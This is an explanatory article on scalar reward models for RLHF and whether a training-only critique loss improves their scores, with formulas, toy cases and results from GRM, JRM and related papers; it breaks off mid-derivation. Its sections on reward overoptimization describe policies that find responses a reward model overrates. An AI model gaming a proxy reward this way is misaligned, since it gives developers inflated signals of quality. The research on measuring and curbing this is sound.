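# Critique writing as a training-only task for scalar reward models

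## What a scalar reward model is and where a critique can enter

A reward model is a neural network that rates the output of another model. Developers use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that steers a large language model toward responses people prefer. People cannot rate every response produced during this training, so they compare a limited number of pairs, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons to rate responses in their place. A scalar reward model, the simplest kind, takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number.

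Since 2024, several research groups have also trained scalar reward models to predict text, token by token. The text is usually a critique, which describes what is good or bad about the particular response. In one variant, the model writes no critique after training and returns only a number, as before. This number matches people's preferences more often than it did without the extra task, but researchers disagree about why.

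### From preference pairs to a score

A scalar reward model usually starts life as a pretrained language model. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the common construction. The prompt $x$ and the response $y$ enter the network as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The backbone, which is the bulk of the network, turns each token into a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that also reflects the tokens before it. In an ordinary language model, a language head then converts hidden states into predictions of the next token. A scalar reward model has a reward head in that place, often no more than one linear layer, which converts the hidden state $h$ at the final token into the score:

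$$r(x, y) = h \cdot w$$

The backbone brings its pretrained weights with it. The weights $w$ of the reward head start out random, because pretraining never involved scoring anything.

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one preferred and one rejected. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952. It sets the probability that the preferred response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$ at

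$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

The preference loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, $-\log P$, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose the model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.69, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17, and training would change the scores much more strongly, to close or reverse the gap.

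The probabilities and the loss depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes neither, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and researchers who compare several reward models must first shift their scores to a common zero. The formula also allows for disagreement and error among annotators. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drew 300,000 artificial preference labels from the formula, using a large reward model's scores as the truth, and 33.6 percent of the labels differed from what a noiseless annotator would have chosen.

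A preference label also doesn't include the reasons for the preference. Huo and colleagues give the example of a question about the function of mitochondria. An existing reward model scored a short, correct answer at 1.23 and a long answer that described the wrong function at −0.92. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap amounts to a 90 percent preference for the correct answer. But we can't tell from the two scores whether the model responded to correctness or to brevity, and training on a label that favored the short answer would have reinforced either habit equally.

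### What the score is for, and how it fails

The simplest use of the score is best-of-n selection. A language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. No weights change. Reinforcement learning goes further and alters the language model itself (the "policy", in the terms of that field) so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point:

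$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution of responses has moved. Researchers also use KL divergence for best-of-n selection, where they conventionally compute it from $n$ alone, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives about 1.8 for choosing among 16 responses and about 8.0 for choosing among 8,192.

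Both methods search for responses with high scores. Because the score only approximates what people want, the search also finds responses that the reward model overrates, and it finds more of them as the optimization gets stronger. The result is reward overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

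Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement. Human labels in the necessary quantity were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and they then optimized against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n selection followed

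$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how much true quality the early optimization buys and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and anything beyond that point is wasted or harmful. The formula came from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000 and went on to predict the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

More preference data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score they could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000, which raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 percent. This slow growth is a good reason to look for a training signal other than more comparisons.

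The other standard measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response receives the higher score. Random guessing yields 50 percent. The source of the test pairs matters a great deal. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained on one large collection of preferences, set aside 8,000 pairs from it for an in-distribution test, and added separate test sets with prompts and responses unlike those in training. Accuracy on these separate sets is called out-of-distribution accuracy. The two failures are related because optimization moves the policy toward responses that the training data did not contain.

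Scalar reward models have a reputation for doing poorly on unfamiliar data, and recent evidence mostly supports this. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary scalar reward model with a generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation and states its score as text. Both used the same 4-billion-parameter backbone. On familiar data, the scalar model ranked responses better, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.61. On RM-Bench, an out-of-distribution test, it scored lower, at 75.7 percent against 81.3. The two models were level on that test's easy pairs, but the scalar model did worse on the hard ones, where style is most misleading (61.6 against 75.9). On a second out-of-distribution test, PPE Correctness, the scalar model kept a small lead. Each figure comes from a single training run.

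The same researchers also trained a language model by reinforcement learning against each reward model. Their own system, which reasons in text before it scores, produced the strongest policy. That policy had a win rate of 58.5 percent against the policy trained on the ordinary scalar score and 56.9 percent against the starting model, which had received no such training. These similar win rates suggest that optimizing against the scalar score achieved little, though the gap between them is too small to establish that it did harm.

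### Three uses of a critique

If preference labels contain little information about why one response is better, a critique is an obvious way to add it. A critique can enter a scalar reward model in more than one place, and where it enters determines both how much computation scoring takes and what explains any improvement.

One option is to supply the critique as input. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a critique of every response, appended it to the response, and trained the reward model on the combined text. They estimated that one good critique was worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs, but poor critiques reduced accuracy. For a reward model that started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning problems from 54.5 to 75.0 percent, while critiques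 by a small chat model lowered it to 43.1 percent. Another drawback is that the outside model must write a new critique for every response to be scored.

The reward model can instead write the critique itself before producing the score. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the language head alongside the reward head. Their model, CLoud, first writes a critique and then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique together. They argued that an ordinary reward model has to do all its judging in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network), whereas writing a critique lets it work through the response in steps.

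Writing out an evaluation before scoring takes time, because a language model writes one token after another and each token needs a further pass. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) replaced the written evaluations of a generative reward model with sequences of vectors about nine times shorter. Total judging time fell by a factor of 6.1 to 7.0, so most of the time had gone into producing text. Average accuracy was 69.0 percent, against 68.1 for the version that wrote its evaluations out. Every score takes this extra time, and a single experiment can require a great many scores. The best-of-n tests by Aouad and colleagues involved 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, or more than a million scores for each reward model. In their survey of the field, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) advise that lightweight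 or staged checking may be more practical where volumes are high.

When critiques are used only in training, the language head learns to predict them, but the model never generates one when it scores. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train JRM, a reward model for image editing. After training, only the backbone and the reward head run during scoring, so a score takes the same compute as in an ordinary reward model. The critiques still have to be written once for training, and GPT-5 wrote 200,000 of them for JRM.

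*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, sorts reward models into scalar, generative and "semi-scalar", the last of which produce a score together with a critique. In these terms, CLoud is semi-scalar. A model that writes critiques only during training is harder to place, because it is trained like a semi-scalar model but produces only a score when used.

### Why the training-only critique is a puzzle

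In CLoud, the critique is part of the input to the reward head, so a different critique can produce a different score, and possibly a better one. When the critique is only a training target, the score depends on the prompt and response alone, and deleting the language head after training would not change it. Critiques can then affect the score only by changing the network's weights during training.

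The JRM paper compares this to how human experts develop. Beginners analyze each case explicitly, and with enough practice that analysis becomes quick, reliable judgment. The comparison assumes that the model has absorbed the substance of the critiques, which is the point in dispute.

The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), introduced in the 2024 work on hidden states by Yang, Ding and colleagues, also has a text loss (an added training loss for predicting given text) but uses no critiques. In its simplest form, the language head learns only to predict the preferred response, yet out-of-distribution accuracy still improves. Ankner and colleagues classed that text loss as regularization, a constraint that limits overfitting without supplying new facts about the examples, and distinguished it from their own, which was meant to produce critiques. This distinction is much harder to draw for a model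 that never writes a critique when scoring, because its accuracy would be expected to rise whether it had learned from the critiques or merely overfitted less.

The gain may come from the content of the critiques or from the effect that any text loss has on the network. If any text works, developers can use the responses they already have and avoid paying for 200,000 critiques from a leading model. If the content matters, the quality of the critiques becomes a main concern in building the reward model.

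One view is that predicting any kind of text preserves useful features of the pretrained backbone that training on preferences alone would damage. Others think the benefit comes from the critique's content, because it specifies which qualities of a response to judge, while a bare preference label does not. Those who favor the CLoud approach argue that a critique is most useful when the model writes it before scoring, because only then can the score draw on an explicit analysis of the response.

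## How a text loss changes the score when no text is written

A text loss can change the score because the language head and the reward head share one backbone. Training the model to predict critiques changes the backbone's weights, so the same prompt and response later produce a different hidden state and therefore a different score, though not necessarily a better one.

### One training step

GRM and JRM combine their two losses with the same formula:

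$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

The text-loss weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives an ordinary scalar reward model. $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference loss. In its basic form, $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for training language models, the negative log probability of each token of the target text given everything before it. The losses can also be combined in other ways. *HAF-RM*, for example, adds a constraint on token-level probabilities to the reward loss.

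In a training step with critiques, the network processes the prompt with each response in a preference pair, and the reward head produces two scores. The network also processes the critique, and at each position the language head predicts the next token from the true critique up to that point. Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, as in the earlier example, so the preference loss is 0.37, and the text loss averages 1.5 per token. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the total loss is 0.38, and the text loss supplies 4 percent of it. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.7 increases the total to 1.16 and the text loss's share to 90 percent.

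The training program then computes gradients, which show how each loss would change with each weight. The reward head's weights affect only the preference loss, and the language head's weights affect only the text loss. The backbone's weights $\theta$ affect both, so they move in a combined direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\,g_{\text{text}}\big]$$

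Here $g_{\text{pref}}$ and $g_{\text{text}}$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to $\theta$, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. At the next step, the reward head adapts to hidden states that the text loss has helped shape.

### Where the reward head takes its reading

The backbone is a transformer, a network in which each token's hidden state draws on other tokens through a mechanism called attention. Language models use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without this restriction, the network could look up the next token instead of predicting it.

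Suppose a sequence runs from prompt to response to critique, and the reward head reads the hidden state at the end of the response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the end-of-sequence token as a common place for this reading. The critique comes later, so this hidden state can't depend on it. With the weights fixed, deleting the critique or replacing it with unrelated text leaves the score unchanged.

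Training on critiques does, however, change how the network processes the response. The network attends to the response when it predicts the critique's tokens, so the text loss falls if the response's hidden states contain what the critique is about to mention. If critiques often point out arithmetic slips, training favors hidden states in which such slips are easy to detect. But this information may stay in hidden states that the critique's tokens can attend to and not reach the one that the reward head reads, which is the final layer's output at the scoring position. Attention at each layer draws on the outputs of the layer below, so no later token can attend to that final output. The text loss acts on it directly only if the language head also uses it to predict the critique's first token.

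If the reward head instead scores from the hidden state after the critique, the score depends on the critique's words. Deleting the critique then creates a mismatch, because the head must score from a kind of hidden state it was not trained on. CLoud avoids this by writing a critique every time it scores. Lee and colleagues point out that a smaller mismatch remains, because a model trained on a fixed set of critiques must score from its own critiques, which drift away from the fixed set as training proceeds. Their system, LatentRM, trains its scorer on reasoning that the model has just generated.

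JRM has to compute its score before the critique if training is to match use. Yang, Long and colleagues add a learnable special token, whose final hidden state goes to the reward head, and describe it as "appended to the input sequence". This wording leaves unclear whether the input includes the critique, but their formulas compute the hidden state from the images and the editing instruction alone, both in training and in use. The way they made the critiques also suggests that the token comes before the critique. They gave the model that wrote the critiques a score from 1 to 4 for each edited image and told it to justify that score. A reward head placed after such a critique could have inferred the score from the text and learned little about the image.

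The same formulas make the link between critique and score look tighter than it is under causal attention. In one of them, the language head generates the entire critique from the single hidden state that the reward head reads. That hidden state would then have to contain everything in the critique, and Yang, Long and colleagues argue that the text loss makes it sufficient for generating the evaluation. Their loss formula, however, conditions each token on the images, the instruction and the earlier tokens of the critique, as an ordinary language model does. In such a model, the critique's tokens can attend to the images directly rather than through the scoring token. The text loss then encourages useful features somewhere in the backbone but doesn't ensure that they reach the hidden state that the reward head reads.

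GRM doesn't have this ordering problem. Its target text is the preferred response, which is part of the input in both training and use, so no text is missing when the model scores.

### When a text-loss step lowers the preference loss

The effect of one small step on the text loss follows from a first-order approximation, which treats the preference loss as a straight slope near the current weights:

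$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta - \epsilon\alpha\, g_{\text{text}}) \approx L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) - \epsilon\alpha\;\, g_{\text{pref}} \cdot g_{\text{text}}$$

The preference loss falls only if the inner product $g_{\text{pref}} \cdot g_{\text{text}}$ is positive, which means the two gradients point broadly the same way. Researchers usually divide the inner product by the gradients' lengths to get their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

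*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single weight $\theta$, a main loss $(\theta - 10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, both losses fall as $\theta$ rises, so the gradient similarity is 1. A gradient step on the auxiliary loss alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves $\theta$ to −16 and cuts the main loss from 900 to 676. At $\theta = 5$, the gradient similarity is −1, and a step with the same learning rate moves $\theta$ to 4 and raises the main loss from 25 to 36. An auxiliary loss can therefore help early in training and do harm later, even though neither loss function has changed.

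Du and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs, training a network to recognize one class of object with a second class as an auxiliary task. For similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, the two tasks' gradients were more similar, and the auxiliary task sped up early learning but barely changed final accuracy. For unrelated classes, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, the similarity was mostly negative, and training on both tasks lowered accuracy throughout. They proposed dropping the auxiliary gradient whenever the similarity falls below zero. For the unrelated classes, this rule eventually restored the accuracy of training on one task, but it took effect only after about 15,000 steps, partly because similarity estimates from small batches are noisy.

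JRM offers indirect evidence that the gradients agree. Its ranking loss fell faster and more steadily with the text loss than without it. Positive inner products between the gradients would make the training loss fall faster. Yang, Long and colleagues conclude that the two objectives complement each other.

Developers want a reward model to have a lower preference loss on unfamiliar prompts and responses, so the relevant inner product is between $g_{\text{text}}$ and the gradient of the loss on those unfamiliar pairs. Its sign can be the opposite of the sign of the inner product with the training-loss gradient. If the training pairs teach the model a bad habit, such as favoring long answers, a text loss that counteracts the habit will slow the fall of the training loss but still improve the model, as regularization often does. In that case, the rule of Du and colleagues would discard a useful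 text gradient if applied to a reward model.

The approximation also covers only one step. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) takes a similarity of 0 to mean that the auxiliary task has no impact on the primary one. That holds for a single small step, but over many steps an auxiliary loss can move the weights to where the main loss has a different gradient. Du and colleagues are more cautious and warn that similarity is a local measure and can't support conclusions about training as a whole.

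### A toy case with two features

A text loss could change the score without changing the fit to the training data, as a model small enough to solve by hand shows. Suppose the backbone extracts two features of a response, its length and its correctness, and in every training pair the preferred response is both the longer one and the correct one. The preference labels then provide no way to tell the two features apart.

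Let the backbone multiply length by a scale $a_1$ and correctness by a scale $a_2$, and let the reward head give the results weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the preferred response exceeds the rejected one by one unit on each feature, the difference between their scores is

$$m = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$$

Many pairs of weights produce the same $m$. Gradient descent on the head, starting from zero, selects the pair with the smallest norm (the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$), because every update is a multiple of $(a_1, a_2)$:

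$$w_i = \frac{m\,a_i}{a_1^2 + a_2^2}, \qquad \text{share of feature } i = \frac{w_i a_i}{m} = \frac{a_i^2}{a_1^2 + a_2^2}$$

The square appears because the scale enters the score twice, once in the hidden state and once in the weight the head learns for it. With $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, correctness accounts for 1/2 of the score difference. Raising $a_2$ to 2 increases its share to 4/5.

Both models have the same score difference on the training pairs, and therefore the same loss. They differ when the features disagree, as in the earlier example of a short, correct answer about mitochondria and a long, wrong one. The correct answer's score minus the wrong one's is then $m\,(a_2^2 - a_1^2)/(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$. The last column of the table shows this difference for $m = 2$, converted into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula.

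| Scale of length, $a_1$ | Scale of correctness, $a_2$ | Correctness's share of the score | Probability given to the short, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 4/5 | 77% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/5 | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 50% |

A text loss can produce the second row in two ways. The pretrained backbone may start with $a_2 = 1$, and training on critiques that repeatedly mention errors may strengthen its representation of correctness to $a_2 = 2$. Or the pretrained backbone may already have $a_2 = 2$, and the text loss may prevent preference training from reducing it to 1. Preference training can reduce $a_2$ even though correctness predicts every label, because the head's random starting weight on correctness may be negative. Shrinking that feature then lowers the preference loss until the weight turns positive.

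The two histories end with the same scales, head and score for every response, so an experimenter can't distinguish them by measuring the finished model's accuracy. To distinguish them, the experimenter would have to know $a_2$ before training, or replace the critiques with text that could preserve the feature but not teach it.

The toy case also shows that a feature can be available without the head using it. The preference loss's gradient with respect to $a_2$ is proportional to $w_2$, so if the head gives correctness no weight, raising $a_2$ doesn't reduce the loss at first, and the inner product is zero. But a larger $a_2$ increases the size of the gradient with respect to $w_2$, so the head may start using the feature in later steps. A similarity of 0 can therefore come before a real effect. This doesn't happen if length has already separated the training pairs by a wide margin, because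 the gradient is then too small to change the head much. At a score difference of 5, it is less than 1 percent of its maximum.

The bottom row of the table shows another way a text loss can fail. Critiques that comment on length and style as often as on correctness could double both scales and leave the shares unchanged. A text loss may also not raise $a_2$ at all, since the language head can instead use a faint feature by giving it a larger weight.

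The 4/5 figure also depends on plain gradient descent. GRM and JRM both used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. In the toy case, this cancels the advantage that the larger scale has within the head, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ grow equally and correctness gets 2/3 of the score. With AdamW, the effect has the same direction but is smaller.

### Why the weights in different papers don't compare

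GRM uses $\alpha = 0.01$ by default and JRM uses $\alpha = 0.7$. Because $\alpha$ multiplies a different quantity in each system, JRM does not necessarily rely on text 70 times as heavily.

The gradients enter the update in the ratio $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.0101 for GRM and 2.33 for JRM. GRM then shrinks its text loss further. Write $S$ for the total negative log probability of the preferred response, summed over its tokens. In place of $S$ itself, Yang, Ding and colleagues minimize

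$$-\log \sigma(-0.1\,S) = \log\big(1 + e^{0.1 S}\big)$$

They chose this form so that the same settings would work for two related losses in their experiments. Its slope with respect to $S$ is $0.1\,\sigma(0.1\,S)$. For a 200-token response with an average loss of 1 per token, $S$ is 200, the sigmoid is practically 1, and the slope is 0.1. The effective weight on the summed text loss is therefore about $0.0101 \times 0.1$, or 0.001.

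Their experiments with the plain loss $S$ fit this calculation. The plain loss needed its own $\alpha$, and 0.001 gave higher accuracy than 0.005 on five of six tests. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 400,000 training pairs, its accuracy was within half a point of the default version's on every test.

For JRM, the effect depends heavily on whether the text loss is summed or averaged over the critique's tokens. Yang, Long and colleagues write it as a sum, but their code may take an average. They trained with PyTorch and Transformers, software libraries whose standard language-model loss is an average, and authors often write a sum in the formula when their code averages. The paper doesn't specify which they used. The table assumes 200 tokens of text in both systems.

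| System | $\alpha$ | Weight on the summed text loss, relative to the preference loss | Weight on the average loss per token, relative to the preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| JRM, if its loss is an average | 0.7 | 0.012 | 2.3 |
| JRM, if its loss is a sum | 0.7 | 2.3 | 467 |

JRM thus gives text about 12 times the weight that GRM does if it averages the text loss, and about 2,300 times if it sums it. Averaging is more plausible, because with a sum the critiques would have dominated the backbone's updates so heavily that a good ranking model would be surprising. Even at 12 times, predicting critiques is a large part of what JRM's backbone learns to do, whereas the text loss constrains GRM's backbone only lightly.

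Other differences remain after this conversion. The preference gradient shrinks as the model learns to separate the training pairs, so the balance between the losses changes during training even when $\alpha$ is fixed. A language model can also usually predict a typical chat response more easily than a detailed evaluation of an edited image. GRM's main experiments trained only small added matrices (LoRA), which limits how much the backbone can change. The best $\alpha$ can also vary within one system. When GRM used a linear reward head instead of its usual two-layer one, it worked better at $\alpha = 0.001$. The size of $\alpha$ alone is therefore poor evidence about whether a text loss preserves features or teaches them. A fairer comparison would measure the size of both gradients on the shared weights.

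### Joint or sequential training

Developers can also train on the text first and then on preferences. MATH-Minos (2024), a system for checking mathematical solutions, does this with written evaluations. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar order for a generative reward model, with large-scale unsupervised training before supervised fine-tuning. Critic-RM (2024) shifts the weight from critiques to preferences during training.

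Sequential training removes the need to choose $\alpha$, and the text loss no longer competes with the preference loss in the final stage. In the one-weight example from Du and colleagues, joint training with loss weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ settles at $\theta = 10(1-\alpha)$, which is 9.9 for $\alpha = 0.01$ but only 3 for $\alpha = 0.7$. Sequential training goes to 0 in its first stage and then to 10, the best point for the main loss, and the first stage has no effect on the result. But many settings of a reward model's weights fit the training pairs equally well, as every row of the toy table does, so the first stage can influence which of these settings the second stage reaches.

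The drawback of sequential training is that nothing protects the features during the second stage. If a text loss helps by preserving the backbone, it has to be active while the preference loss is degrading it, so sequential training should lose much of the benefit. If critiques help through their content, either sequential or joint training could work. Training the same model on the same critiques both ways would therefore be informative, but only success with sequential training would be easy to interpret, because failure could also mean that the model had learned from the critiques and then forgotten.

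Another weakness of joint training is that the text loss does not depend on whether the text helps with scoring. Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters in models that reason in text before they score. In one version, the text generator and the scorer had separate objectives. In the other, LatentRM, the generator learned to write text that made the scorer more accurate. On familiar data, the average rank correlation was 0.718 for an ordinary scalar reward model, 0.756 with separate objectives and 0.759 for LatentRM, so separate objectives achieved almost all of the gain. But the scorer could read the text in both versions, whereas a training-only critique has to improve scores when there is no text to read.

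### The cost in training

The amount of computation a text loss adds depends mainly on whether the text is new. GRM predicts a response that the network has to process anyway, so the extra work is mostly running the language head, which computes a value for every entry in the vocabulary at each token. One of GRM's alternative losses compares the model with its original version and so needs a copy of the original, but the default loss doesn't. Yang, Ding and colleagues report 30.4 GPU hours for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs and 93.6 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. They give no times for the same models without the text loss, so the increase is unknown.

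Adding a 200-token critique to a 600-token prompt and response makes the sequence a third longer and increases the computation for that example by at least a third. Training JRM, which has 8 billion parameters, took 40 to 50 GPU hours in total, or about six hours on eight GPUs. This doesn't include the computation other models used to write the critiques.

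## The case that a text loss preserves the pretrained network

During pretraining, a language model learns features that help tell good responses from bad ones, such as whether an answer stays on topic or contradicts itself. On the preservation view, a text loss protects these features during preference training, because the language head can still predict text well only if the backbone keeps the features needed for prediction.

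If a text loss helps by preserving the pretrained network, text unrelated to the responses should help almost as much as text about them. The gain should also be larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and other ways of protecting the pretrained features should work too. Most of the evidence comes from GRM, but adding a text loss is an older practice.

### Two precedents

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the model now known as GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). They pretrained it on books, added a new output layer for each language task, and fine-tuned the whole network on the task loss plus 0.5 times a text loss on the task's own input. They wrote that this extra loss improved generalization and sped up training.

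Radford and colleagues' own ablation is less favorable. Across eight tasks, the average score was 74.7 with the text loss and 75.0 without it. The text loss helped by 0.5 to 1.6 points on four tasks and hurt by 0.7 to 2.6 points on the other four. They saw a trend in which larger datasets benefited and smaller ones did not, although the largest gain came on a task with only about 2,500 examples. Removing pretraining altogether cut the average by about 15 points, to 59.9, so the model relied heavily on its pretrained features, yet a loss that might have protected them did not raise the average. But each task's test data resembled its training data, and damage to general features should matter least under those conditions.

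A verifier, which estimates the probability that a solution to a math problem is correct, is more similar to a scalar reward model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers on 100 sampled solutions to each problem. They added an unweighted text loss on human-written solutions, repeating these until the two kinds of data were equal in quantity. They called the joint objective "a strict improvement" over training on verification alone.

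Their explanation was that a verifier benefits from a better grasp of the language in which the solutions are written. That is adaptation to a new kind of text, not preservation of what the network already had. Adaptation would also explain why their verifiers did slightly better when they started from the model that generated the solutions, which was already fine-tuned on such text, than when they started from the original pretrained model. The text could also have taught some mathematics, since it consisted of correct solutions to the training problems. The verifiers are therefore a good precedent for joint training but weak evidence that a text loss preserves the pretrained network.

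### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how fine-tuning can do damage through feature distortion, even while it fits the training data perfectly. A random head's first predictions are poor, so gradient descent changes the head and the backbone together to reduce the errors. The backbone's features change more for inputs like the training data than for other inputs. The head ends up suited to the changed features and makes errors on inputs whose features changed less.

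A network with two inputs and one feature illustrates this. The feature is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, the head multiplies it by $v$, and the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Suppose pretraining has produced $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The feature then needs no change, and the head only needs to reach $v = 2$. Now let $x_2$ be zero throughout the training data and let $v$ start at 0.

Gradient descent never changes $b_2$, because $x_2$ contributes nothing to the training error. It raises $v$ and $b_1$ together, and in the limit of small steps $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when $v b_1 = 2$, at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The network now fits every training example, but it multiplies $x_2$ by 1.25 instead of 2.

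Training only the head, known as linear probing, would have produced $v = 2$ and the correct output everywhere. Adding a loss that held $b_1$ at 1 while the head learned would have done the same. According to the preservation view, a text loss has this effect.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks with good pretrained features and training data that leave some directions uncovered. In that setting the error on unfamiliar data persists throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. They then tested the theory on image classifiers:

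| Training method | Average accuracy, familiar images | Average accuracy, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The last method trains a good head before the backbone can change. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. With the head trained first, the distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009. However, fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two "unfamiliar" test sets that closely copied the training data, and it can also do better when the pretrained features are poor.

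### How GRM uses the idea

Yang and colleagues cite feature distortion as the reason for GRM's text loss. GRM's usual reward head has two layers. The first turns the hidden state into 1,024 numbers, negative values become zero, and the second produces the score.

They tried three text losses. One is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Let $\pi$ be the distribution that the language head produces and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that of the original model:

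$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the original model. A reference-free version omits $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The default, used in the earlier comparison of weights, is a supervised loss on the preferred response alone.

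### From an adversary to a text loss

The formal argument for these losses begins with a reward model that trains against an adversary:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi J(\theta, \pi) \Big\}, \qquad J(\theta,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The adversary is the policy that maximizes $J$, the same penalized score as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much its success counts against the reward model. The best such policy has a known formula:

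$$\pi^*_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

Here $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z_\theta(x)\big]$$

If we substitute this into $J$, the adversary's best result comes to the average of $\beta \log Z_\theta(x)$. Computing $Z_\theta(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so Yang and colleagues remove it with an assumption. They take a fixed source of responses, the "calibration policy", whose average score is zero. Averaging the score formula over those responses then gives

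$$\max_\pi J = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}\big[\log \pi^*_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Only the first term depends on $\theta$, so weakening the adversary means raising the probability that $\pi^*_\theta$ assigns to the calibration responses. If these are the preferred responses in the training data, the result is a supervised text loss. The zero average does not affect the preference loss, because adding a constant to all scores leaves that loss unchanged.

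The DPO loss comes from the preference loss itself. If we rewrite a share of that loss with the same score formula, $Z_\theta(x)$ cancels in the difference between the two scores and the DPO loss remains. The full objective is

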